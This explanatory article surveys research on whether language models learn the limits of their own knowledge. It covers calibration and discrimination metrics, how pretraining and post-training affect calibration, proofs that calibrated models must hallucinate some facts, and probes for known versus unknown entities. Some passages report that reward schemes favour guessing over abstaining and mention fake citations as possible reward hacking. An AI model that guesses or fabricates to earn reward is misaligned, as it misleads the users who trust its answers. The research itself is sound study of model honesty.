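# When language models learn the limits of their own knowledge: pretraining or post-training

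## What it means for a model to know the limits of its knowledge

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation. They usually answer factual questions fluently, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model has any information about which questions it can answer. Any such information must come from training. It could come from pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus, or from post-training, which is all the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

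The question has no single answer, because "knowing one's limits" names at least four different properties.

- Calibrated output probabilities: the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. Of the answers with 70% probability, 70% are right.
- An internal signal: a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token) that differs between questions it can and cannot answer. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from activations.
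- A verbal report: what the model writes about its own knowledge, such as "I am 80% sure" or "I don't know".
- Abstention: declining to answer because the answer is not known, as distinct from refusing a harmful request.

A model can have any one of these without the others, and they need not appear at the same stage of training.

### Finding the boundary

All four properties refer to a knowledge boundary, the division between the questions a given model answers correctly and reliably and those it does not. Researchers cannot locate this boundary from the training data, since a model may fail to reproduce a fact that appeared there. Instead, they ask the model each question many times, because the software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the answer can change between attempts.

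Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a labelling scheme that later work has adapted. They asked a Google model each question under ten prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right under every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right under only some prompts. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave Belmopan and sometimes the correct answer, Punta Gorda. A fact was "weakly known" if the right answer appeared only in the random samples, and "unknown" if it never appeared. By this test, 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown.

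*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) applied a simpler version of this scheme to 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. It used 8 samples per question and classed a fact as known if at least six were right (75%), weak if two to five were (25% or more), and unknown otherwise. A fact with one right answer in 8 samples is therefore unknown, whereas the older scheme classes a fact as at least weakly known if even one of its 160 random samples is right.

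Labels for weakly known facts are also less stable than labels for known or unknown ones. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh samples for about 5,000 facts from one model, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. Chance explains part of the difference, because a model that gets a fact right a quarter of the time has a 37% chance of giving at most one right answer in eight. An experiment that compares only known and unknown facts therefore sets an easier task than the one a deployed model faces. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the boundary as a frontier that depends on the task, the domain and the prompt, so a boundary label also describes a model under a particular way of asking.

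Output consistency is a separate quantity that measures agreement among the samples, or how strongly a model's probability is concentrated on one answer, right or wrong. A model that names the same wrong capital in all eight samples is perfectly consistent but still doesn't know the fact.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once each answer has a confidence attached, from whatever source, there are two ways to grade the confidences, and they can give opposite verdicts.

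Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those differences in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

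Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUC (also written AUROC), which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

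Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives 60% as its confidence every time. All 100 answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the calibration error is zero. The AUC compares the confidence of each of the 60 right answers with that of each of the 40 wrong ones. All 2,400 pairs are ties, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

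If the same model instead states 99% confidence on the 60 right answers and 98% on the 40 wrong ones, every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUC is 1. But its average confidence is 98.6% and its accuracy is 60%, a calibration error of about 0.39. A user who took the stated confidence at face value would trust every answer, though an engineer who noticed the one-point difference could filter out every mistake. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) works through a similar pair of small examples and concludes that calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones are logically independent.

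Real measurements come close to the "60% every time" case. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several kinds of confidence in open models of the Qwen2.5 family. On the 842 questions for which every kind was available, the models' stated confidence, after an adjustment to fit accuracy, had a calibration error of 0.033, while agreement among ten sampled answers had an error of 0.068. Stated confidence was therefore better calibrated, but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had the lower error because only 28% of the answers were right and the adjusted confidences stayed close to that figure.

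A high AUC shows that a model's confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, but not that the confidence draws on anything specific to the model. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that used only the difficulty of the question and ignored the answer reached an AUC of 0.83.

### How the four properties come apart

The "60% every time" model is calibrated but needs no internal signal, because its confidence doesn't have to vary between questions. Actual models rank their answers better than that, but not perfectly. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) calibrated the probabilities that four models gave to multiple-choice options by temperature scaling, which stretches or flattens all the probabilities by one fixed factor. The AUC of the calibrated probabilities ranged from 0.62 to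 0.80. At 0.62, a right answer ranked above a wrong one in only 62 of 100 pairs. A single scaling factor can greatly improve calibration, but it adds no information about any particular question.

A model may also have an internal signal without giving a usable verbal report of it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage. Their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, while probes on the same models and questions reach AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8, a real but not strong signal. Ghosh and colleagues found a more extreme case in a 7-billion-parameter base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. Offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea", the model used essentially two,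 and they had to discard its reports. Probes on its activations could still predict whether its sampled answers would agree with one another, with AUCs that peaked above 0.9 on questions of factual recall. Because those probes predicted consistency rather than correctness, they do not show that the base model had a signal for being right.

Some evidence suggests that a model can represent its accuracy separately from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) successfully trained one probe to read a model's accuracy from its activations and another to read the confidence it was about to state. Each probe is a direction in activation space, and the cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so they are almost perpendicular. Activations can therefore shift a long way along the first direction with hardly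 any change along the second.

The gap between verbal report and abstention shows up when wrong answers carry a price. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model with confidence $c$ expects $c - (1-c)\lambda$ from answering, which is at least zero only when

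$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, answering makes sense only above 91% confidence. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question at penalties of up to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but at penalties of 10 and above, its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. If it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold for each penalty, its average penalty-adjusted score would have risen from −0.69 to about zero.

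The stated confidences on that benchmark were badly calibrated (GPT-5-nano's calibration error was 0.48), so the experiment shows that the models did not act on their stated confidence, but not that they would ignore it if it were accurate. Stated confidence can also predict what a model does. In Kumaran's experiment, the models first answered and rated their confidence, and only afterwards chose whether to pass the answer on to a user or replace it with "I don't know". They abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the test. In nearly every case, the stated confidence predicted that later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. This is compatible with the benchmark result, because stated confidence can correlate with a model's inclination to abstain even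 if that inclination does not respond to the stakes.

A model also doesn't have to acquire these properties in a fixed order, since abstention can come first. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, includes questions whose target answer is a marker for "I don't know". Another language model assigns that marker based on the type of question, such as questions about the calories in a particular product or about current statistics with no date attached. A later filter keeps sampled responses that are either fully correct or abstentions. A model could learn a good part of this behavior from the wording of questions alone, with no signal about its own knowledge.

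### The training stages and what each one rewards

Pretraining rewards a model only for giving high probability to the token that actually came next. The loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave as an assistant.

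Midtraining keeps pretraining's next-token objective but changes the text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions with general text. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens for this phase and deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The K2-Horizon team went further and included records of AI agents at work, in the chat format of the finished assistant. Developers usually call the midtrained model the "base model", which complicates comparisons before and after post-training because the base model has already read a good deal of assistant-like text. If it shows some sense of its limits, ordinary web text may not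 be the source. Finding out requires checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before midtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of post-training in most recipes. Like pretraining, it maximises the probability of given text, but the text is a much smaller, curated set of demonstrations of how an assistant should respond. People or models write these demonstrations from their own knowledge, so, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, the fine-tuned model may be being trained to assert facts it never learned in pretraining.

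*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference-tuning methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), as pushing the model toward responses that a judge scores higher. The model no longer imitates a fixed text at this stage. The judge is a human, or a small model trained to predict human preferences. Whether preference tuning makes the model more or less likely to express honest doubt depends on how the judge scores such responses.

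Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses a program instead of a judge to score the model's attempts. The program checks whether a numerical answer is right or whether code runs, and training raises the expected reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that an unambiguous check avoids the noise of a learned reward model, which could overwhelm the training. Under the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better.

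A penalty for wrong answers lowers the expected score from guessing, but it doesn't always lead a model to abstain. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic with the same scoring rule that Wang and colleagues put in their prompts. In one run, the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. With higher penalties it learned to abstain, and at the highest penalty it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

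The order of these stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model had reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. Tracing a property to its stage therefore requires the intermediate checkpoints of the particular model, which are not available for the best-known commercial assistants. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that closed models offer no base model to compare against, so the effect of post-training cannot be separated from the identity of the model. Most of the usable evidence comes from open model families. Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon both come with checkpoints from every stage, as does the smaller model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

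None of the objectives above directly rewards an accurate account of the model's own knowledge, though preference tuning partly does. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) made this point about a broader kind of self-knowledge, a model's awareness of what it is. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human documents, not for making true statements about itself. They thought RLHF does reward such statements, but they were unsure how far such a brief stage can add new concepts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) goes further, saying that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models.

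### Three things fine-tuning could do

Suppose a base model never admits ignorance but, after fine-tuning, answers "I don't know" to most of the questions it would have got wrong. This change in behaviour could have any of three causes.

Fine-tuning might *expose* a signal that the base model already has. In that case, the base model's activations differ between questions it can and cannot answer, a probe could have read the difference, and fine-tuning only links it to a report or an action. Fine-tuning might instead *assemble* a signal by combining partial ones in the base model, such as how familiar a name is and how closely the candidate answers compete, into a new signal that the model is likely to be wrong. Or it might *install* a signal that no method could have read from the base model.

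General accounts of post-training tend to hold that it mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as eliciting and formatting abilities more than teaching them, and *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned new facts slowly in fine-tuning and mostly learned to expose those it already had. But knowing a fact is different from recognizing that one doesn't know it, so the same may not be true of a model learning the limits of its knowledge.

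Comparing a model's behaviour before and after training cannot decide among the three possibilities, however large the improvement. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the confidence that models stated before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), and after fine-tuning the correlation was 0.73. But the first figure comes from verbal reports and the second from a trained probe, as the paper acknowledges. The increase could therefore reflect a new ability or a signal that was present before fine-tuning but missing from the reports.

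Looking inside the model helps up to a point. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared two kinds of training. Teaching a model to state its confidence mostly sharpened a structure that the pretrained model already had. Teaching it to emit a special marker of uncertainty during its reasoning progressively changed the later layers, which the paper interprets as building a new internal state. The first looks like exposing. The second could be assembling or installing, since new activity in the late layers may still draw on information that was legible earlier. Telling these apart requires tests on the base model, and even then a failed probe does not rule out information that a different probe, or the same probe at other layers, might find.

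## Why a pretrained model's probabilities match its accuracy

The more a base model's sampled answers to a question agree, the more likely the majority answer is to be right. Across questions on which 70% of the answers agree, the majority answer is right about 70% of the time. This is surprising because the pretraining loss scores one token at a time and ignores whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and tested it on about sixty models.

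### Confidence in a meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string has its own probability, so no single string's probability measures the model's confidence in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the *semantic confidence*. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille, the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 0.70.

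In symbols, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the string $z$ in reply to the question $x$. The probability of group $k$ and the semantic confidence $c$ are

$$\pi(k) = \sum_{z \text{ in group } k} p(z \mid x), \qquad c = \max_k \pi(k).$$

A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions with $c = 0.7$, the largest group is correct 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value of $c$. The definition covers only the largest group. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect all the smaller groups' probabilities to be calibrated too, which is a much stronger requirement.

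### From a low loss to calibration

The argument starts from a model that is not calibrated. Suppose that on some set of questions its largest group has 70% of the probability, but the true answer falls in that group only 60% of the time. There is an easy way to improve this model. On those questions, multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3, so that the group totals become 60% and 40%. The relative probabilities of different wordings within the largest group stay the same, as do those among the remaining strings. The average loss therefore falls by an amount that depends only on the totals:

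$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ per answer}.$$

The gain is small, but the model doesn't have to learn a single new fact to get it.

Theorem 7 of the paper makes this general. Take any rule $\tau$ that assigns a number to each level of confidence, and adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by $e^{\tau(c)}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule lowers its expected loss. To see why, apply only a tiny fraction of the adjustment. The expected loss then changes at the rate

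$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c - r)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is 1 if the true answer is in the largest group and 0 if it isn't. For a calibrated model, $r$ averages exactly $c$ at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero whatever rule one picks. The loss is also convex in these adjustments, so if a tiny one does not help, a large one does not either. For a miscalibrated model, some rule makes the rate negative, and a small step lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove an approximate version as well, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when little remains to gain.

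This part of the argument is proved, and it holds for any model, trained or not. So to explain why a pretrained model is calibrated, we need to explain why training would leave no gain of this kind.

The argument assumes that pretraining has already made any simple adjustment that would lower the loss. This is far weaker than assuming that the model has reached the lowest possible loss, but nobody has proved it for language models. In the closest result, Błasiok and colleagues (2024) showed that if small networks can carry out a set of adjustments, none of those adjustments would improve the best network of a slightly larger size. Ordinary training does not necessarily find that best network. The assumption helps explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Engineers stop pretraining a language model before its loss on unseen text starts to rise,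 but they often keep training an image classifier after its loss on unseen images starts to rise, because its accuracy is still improving.

It remains to say which adjustments are easy. A language model cannot rescale the probability of a whole answer directly, since it only ever outputs probabilities for the next token. To make a Paris answer less likely, it has to lower the probability of the tokens that lead to one. An answer that opens with "Paris" is already settled, while one that opens with "The" could still go anywhere, and the adjustment has to wait for a later token. At each point, then, the model needs an estimate $g$ of how likely the finished answer is to land in the largest group if it continues with a given token. If the token's original probability is $p$, its adjusted probability is proportional to

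$$p\,\bigl(1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}\bigr).$$

Theorem 10 builds on this to show that a model with access to these estimates needs only a small additional circuit to make the adjustment. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but it is again a conjecture that models learn it easily during training.

The argument implies that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions where it can predict, before writing anything, which answers it is likely to give and how often. This limited self-knowledge concerns what the model will write and requires no separate estimate of whether that is true. The connection with truth comes from the loss, which compares the model's answers with what people wrote. For the same reason, the argument applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common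 human misconceptions.

### Testing the explanation

The theory gives a reason to expect calibration in base models that answer directly. It does not extend to models trained to maximise a reward, because the link between loss and calibration depends on the pretraining loss. It also does not extend to models that reason step by step (chain of thought), because they usually cannot predict their final answer before reasoning.

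Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA (which was hard for GPT-4o). Every prompt included five example answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 answers per question for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and used another language model to group the factual answers by meaning.

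Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters, whether they wrote one word or a sentence. Among these models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, so a model that gets few questions right can be as well calibrated as a stronger one.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Their developers used many different recipes, so this comparison alone does not show which stage of post-training is responsible. A narrower comparison used three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then had preference tuning with DPO. The base model and the supervised version were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version clearly was not. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss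 as pretraining and DPO does not. The narrower comparison covers only one lineage and one preference method, but OpenAI had already reported in 2023 that post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions.

Chain of thought also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems. Base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately unexpectedly became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer across 50 chains of thought was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the chains, because individual chains went wrong in many different ways. If 30 of 50 chains reach the same answer and such answers are nearly always right, a confidence of 0.60 is much too low. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

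Later evidence suggests that long reasoning does not always have this effect. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions and tested several ways of assigning confidence to them. Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. This held for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even on GPQA, a set of expert questions where responses averaged about 2,400 tokens. An important difference from Nakkiran and colleagues' method is that, on multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the samples had to agree on a yes-or-no verdict instead of an open-ended answer. One of the paper's summary measures is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would stay high even if every confidence were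 ten points too high. The theory does not rule out calibration in such models, but something other than the next-token loss would have to explain it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can predict its own answers. They added a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the adapter to reproduce, immediately after the question, the distribution of final answers that the original model had given over 50 samples. The training did not use the correct answers, but it otherwise resembled how Kadavath and colleagues taught models in 2022 to predict whether they would know an answer. In the chain-of-thought setting, the adapter had to predict the answers the model would have reached by reasoning, without reasoning first.

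With three answer styles on GSM8K, this gave 15 cases. Models were well calibrated when the adapter closely matched their answer distribution and had high calibration error when it didn't. Most of the failures were chain-of-thought cases, so the test largely confirms the chain-of-thought prediction a second time. The remaining failure is more informative because it involved no reasoning. The smallest model, when asked for full sentences, was both hard to predict and badly calibrated. But one case, from one family of models on one dataset, is weak evidence for the general claim.

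### When calibration appears during pretraining

If calibration requires few facts, it should appear early in pretraining, long before the model has learned most of what it will know. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the calibration of single-token predictions, a simpler property than semantic calibration, in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 256 to step 143,000. Pythia is a family of open models released with 154 checkpoints each.

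On ordinary text, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at the very start of training. Accuracy then kept rising while calibration error stayed low, so the model was well calibrated when it still had much to learn. Progress was slower on facts. When the model had to predict the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, its accuracy in the first thousand steps was almost zero at every level of confidence, and later training improved calibration more than it did on ordinary text.

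The third test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy barely rose above chance at any checkpoint, but calibration error kept falling until the last one, when it rose. Larger Pythia models also had lower calibration error on MMLU than small ones, with similar accuracy and lower confidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of what they can do. A simpler possibility is that a model guessing among four options can become calibrated just by giving each about 25%, whatever the question.

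*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of whole answers from Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and another open model, Marin 8B. For each trivia question, the researchers searched for the model's ten most probable answers, merged those with the same meaning, and used the total probability of the top merged answer as the model's confidence. On the later checkpoints, average calibration error was between about 0.02 and 0.07, and AUC was between 0.87 and 0.90. In the Olmo models, these checkpoints ran from 40% of the way through pretraining to the end, while the smaller model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 59.5% to 65.6%. All of these checkpoints date from before midtraining, so their calibration cannot come from the assistant-like text that developers add at that stage.

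The high AUC comes partly from stable differences between questions. Some facts are so common that every checkpoint knows them, and others so obscure that none does. When Wang and colleagues applied an earlier checkpoint's confidences to later checkpoints' answers, the AUC was still above 0.8. They then looked only at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong, because reused confidences can't show which checkpoint was right. If confidence tracks the model's current knowledge, it should be higher at the checkpoint with the right answer. It was higher there in roughly 63% to 68% of cases, with equal weight given to facts the model had gained and facts it had lost (chance would give 50%). A base model's probabilities do respond to changes in its knowledge, but much less reliably than the overall AUC suggests.

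In the same study, when the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was 10% of the way through pretraining, an adapter trained on correct and incorrect answers could already separate the two well (AUC 0.86). The same adapter worked on the final checkpoint (0.87), but an adapter trained on the final checkpoint did much worse on the early one (0.67). Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that useful features present early in training tend to remain, while later training adds others that the early model lacks.

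### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

Good calibration guarantees that a base model will make up some kinds of fact. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning those, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 true statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything people write about birthdays. Famous people's birthdays recur often, but 2,000 of the statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the corpus. Removing one statement at random would therefore have a 20% chance of leaving the corpus without that birthday. By the same reasoning, a new statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. This method, called the Good–Turing estimate, uses the share of statements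 whose fact appears only once to estimate the chance that a new statement's fact is unseen.

If a model's output matches this kind of text, about 20% of its birthday statements must be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It cannot work out those dates, so if it spreads its guesses over the year, 364 out of 365 will be wrong. About 20% of all the birthday statements it generates will therefore be false, even though its training data contained no errors. The model may recall the birthdays of the people seen once perfectly well, because they are used only to estimate how many people were never seen.

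A model could avoid these errors by only repeating statements from the corpus. But it would then give those statements a total probability of 100%, when their share of real text is 80%, and so it would be miscalibrated by 0.2. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, write Kalai and Vempala's theorem in a form that covers both cases:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \text{small terms}.$$

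The small terms shrink as the corpus grows and as plausible falsehoods come to outnumber truths. The bound is about 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the calibrated model and about 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the model that only repeats its corpus.

Miscalibration in this theorem compares the probability of each generated statement with its frequency in real text, whereas semantic calibration compares the confidence in an answer with its accuracy. The birthday model can be calibrated in both senses. If it is asked for the birthday of someone who isn't in its training data, its most likely date will have a probability of around 1 in 365 and be right about 1 time in 365. Fifty sampled answers would contain about 47 different dates, which is a clear sign that the model hasn't learned the birthday. But any single answer would state a date with no more sign of doubt than if the model had learned it.

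*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound more generally. It compares generating true statements with the seemingly easier task of telling valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. A language model can do this second task by classifying a statement as valid when it assigns the statement a high enough probability. If no method can tell the valid statements from the errors, as with an unseen birthday, a calibrated model must also generate errors. The rate at which it generates them is at least twice its error rate on the classification task, apart from correction terms that include miscalibration. The argument also covers other kinds of error, and none of them requires bad training data.

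Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to well-known books, or about systematic ones such as arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it does so. Without an extra assumption about how evenly probability is spread over individual facts, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. A large enough corpus would not necessarily solve the problem, however, because *Innovation* derives further lower bounds on the hallucination rate that complement the original ones.

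Kalai and Vempala concluded that post-training may be necessary to reduce errors about facts seen once, though Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual grading of models rewards guessing. The bound also suggests making the model less well calibrated on purpose. Miao and Kearns tried this, first with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained the models on facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a hallucination rate below the share of facts seen once. When Miao and Kearns then counted about 6% of the training examples twice, hallucination fell by half in some cases.

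They then fine-tuned small, older transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-Small, they used data in which 28% of the facts appeared only once, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as when a named person was born, stayed about level, though it would have improved slightly under normal training. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased it. Doing both had little or no effect on any of the models.

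The theorem gives only a lower limit on hallucination. More miscalibration lowers that limit, but the actual rate need not fall, and in GPT-2 it sometimes rose. Miao and Kearns think that when the method works, it does so by making the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so that it less often picks a statement it is unsure of. They note that the model may also start to bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. All of these transformer experiments used fine-tuning on synthetic text, and nobody has yet shown the same trade-off in pretraining a large model.

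## Internal signals that separate known from unknown

When a base model has not learned a fact, its answers vary across samples, but each one reads like one the model has learned. A difference in activations between known and unknown facts at the end of the question would be more useful, because post-training could use it to train the model to abstain before it starts answering. Interpretability researchers have found such differences, both for the names of people and things and for whole questions.

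One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation down into a few interpretable parts. The activation at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. The autoencoder turns that list into a much longer one, whose entries researchers call latents, and then rebuilds the original from it. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises every latent that is not zero. Only a few latents are therefore active on any given token, and many of them respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as its sentiment. Each latent has its own direction in activation space. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers *steer* with it. While the model is running, they replace the activation $x$ with

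$$x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, and see how the output changes.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or miss the few it was asked about. Each label also covers a whole entity, so a film with six attributes could count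 as known even if the model got four of them wrong.

They then ran the model on prompts containing each name and recorded which latents were active at the name's last token. For latent $j$, let $f_j^{\text{known}}$ and $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ be the fractions of known and unknown entities on which it is active. Its separation score for unknown entities is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}},$$

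and its score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that fires on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. In the 2B model, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9.

A latent might score high on players only because of something about their names, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the top ones. They also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In the 2B model, the chosen known-entity latent fires on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine", although most of the words in those names are common.

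The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity latent fired on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, as expected, but it did not fire on many of the titles. In the 2B model, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for instance as the names of older songs.

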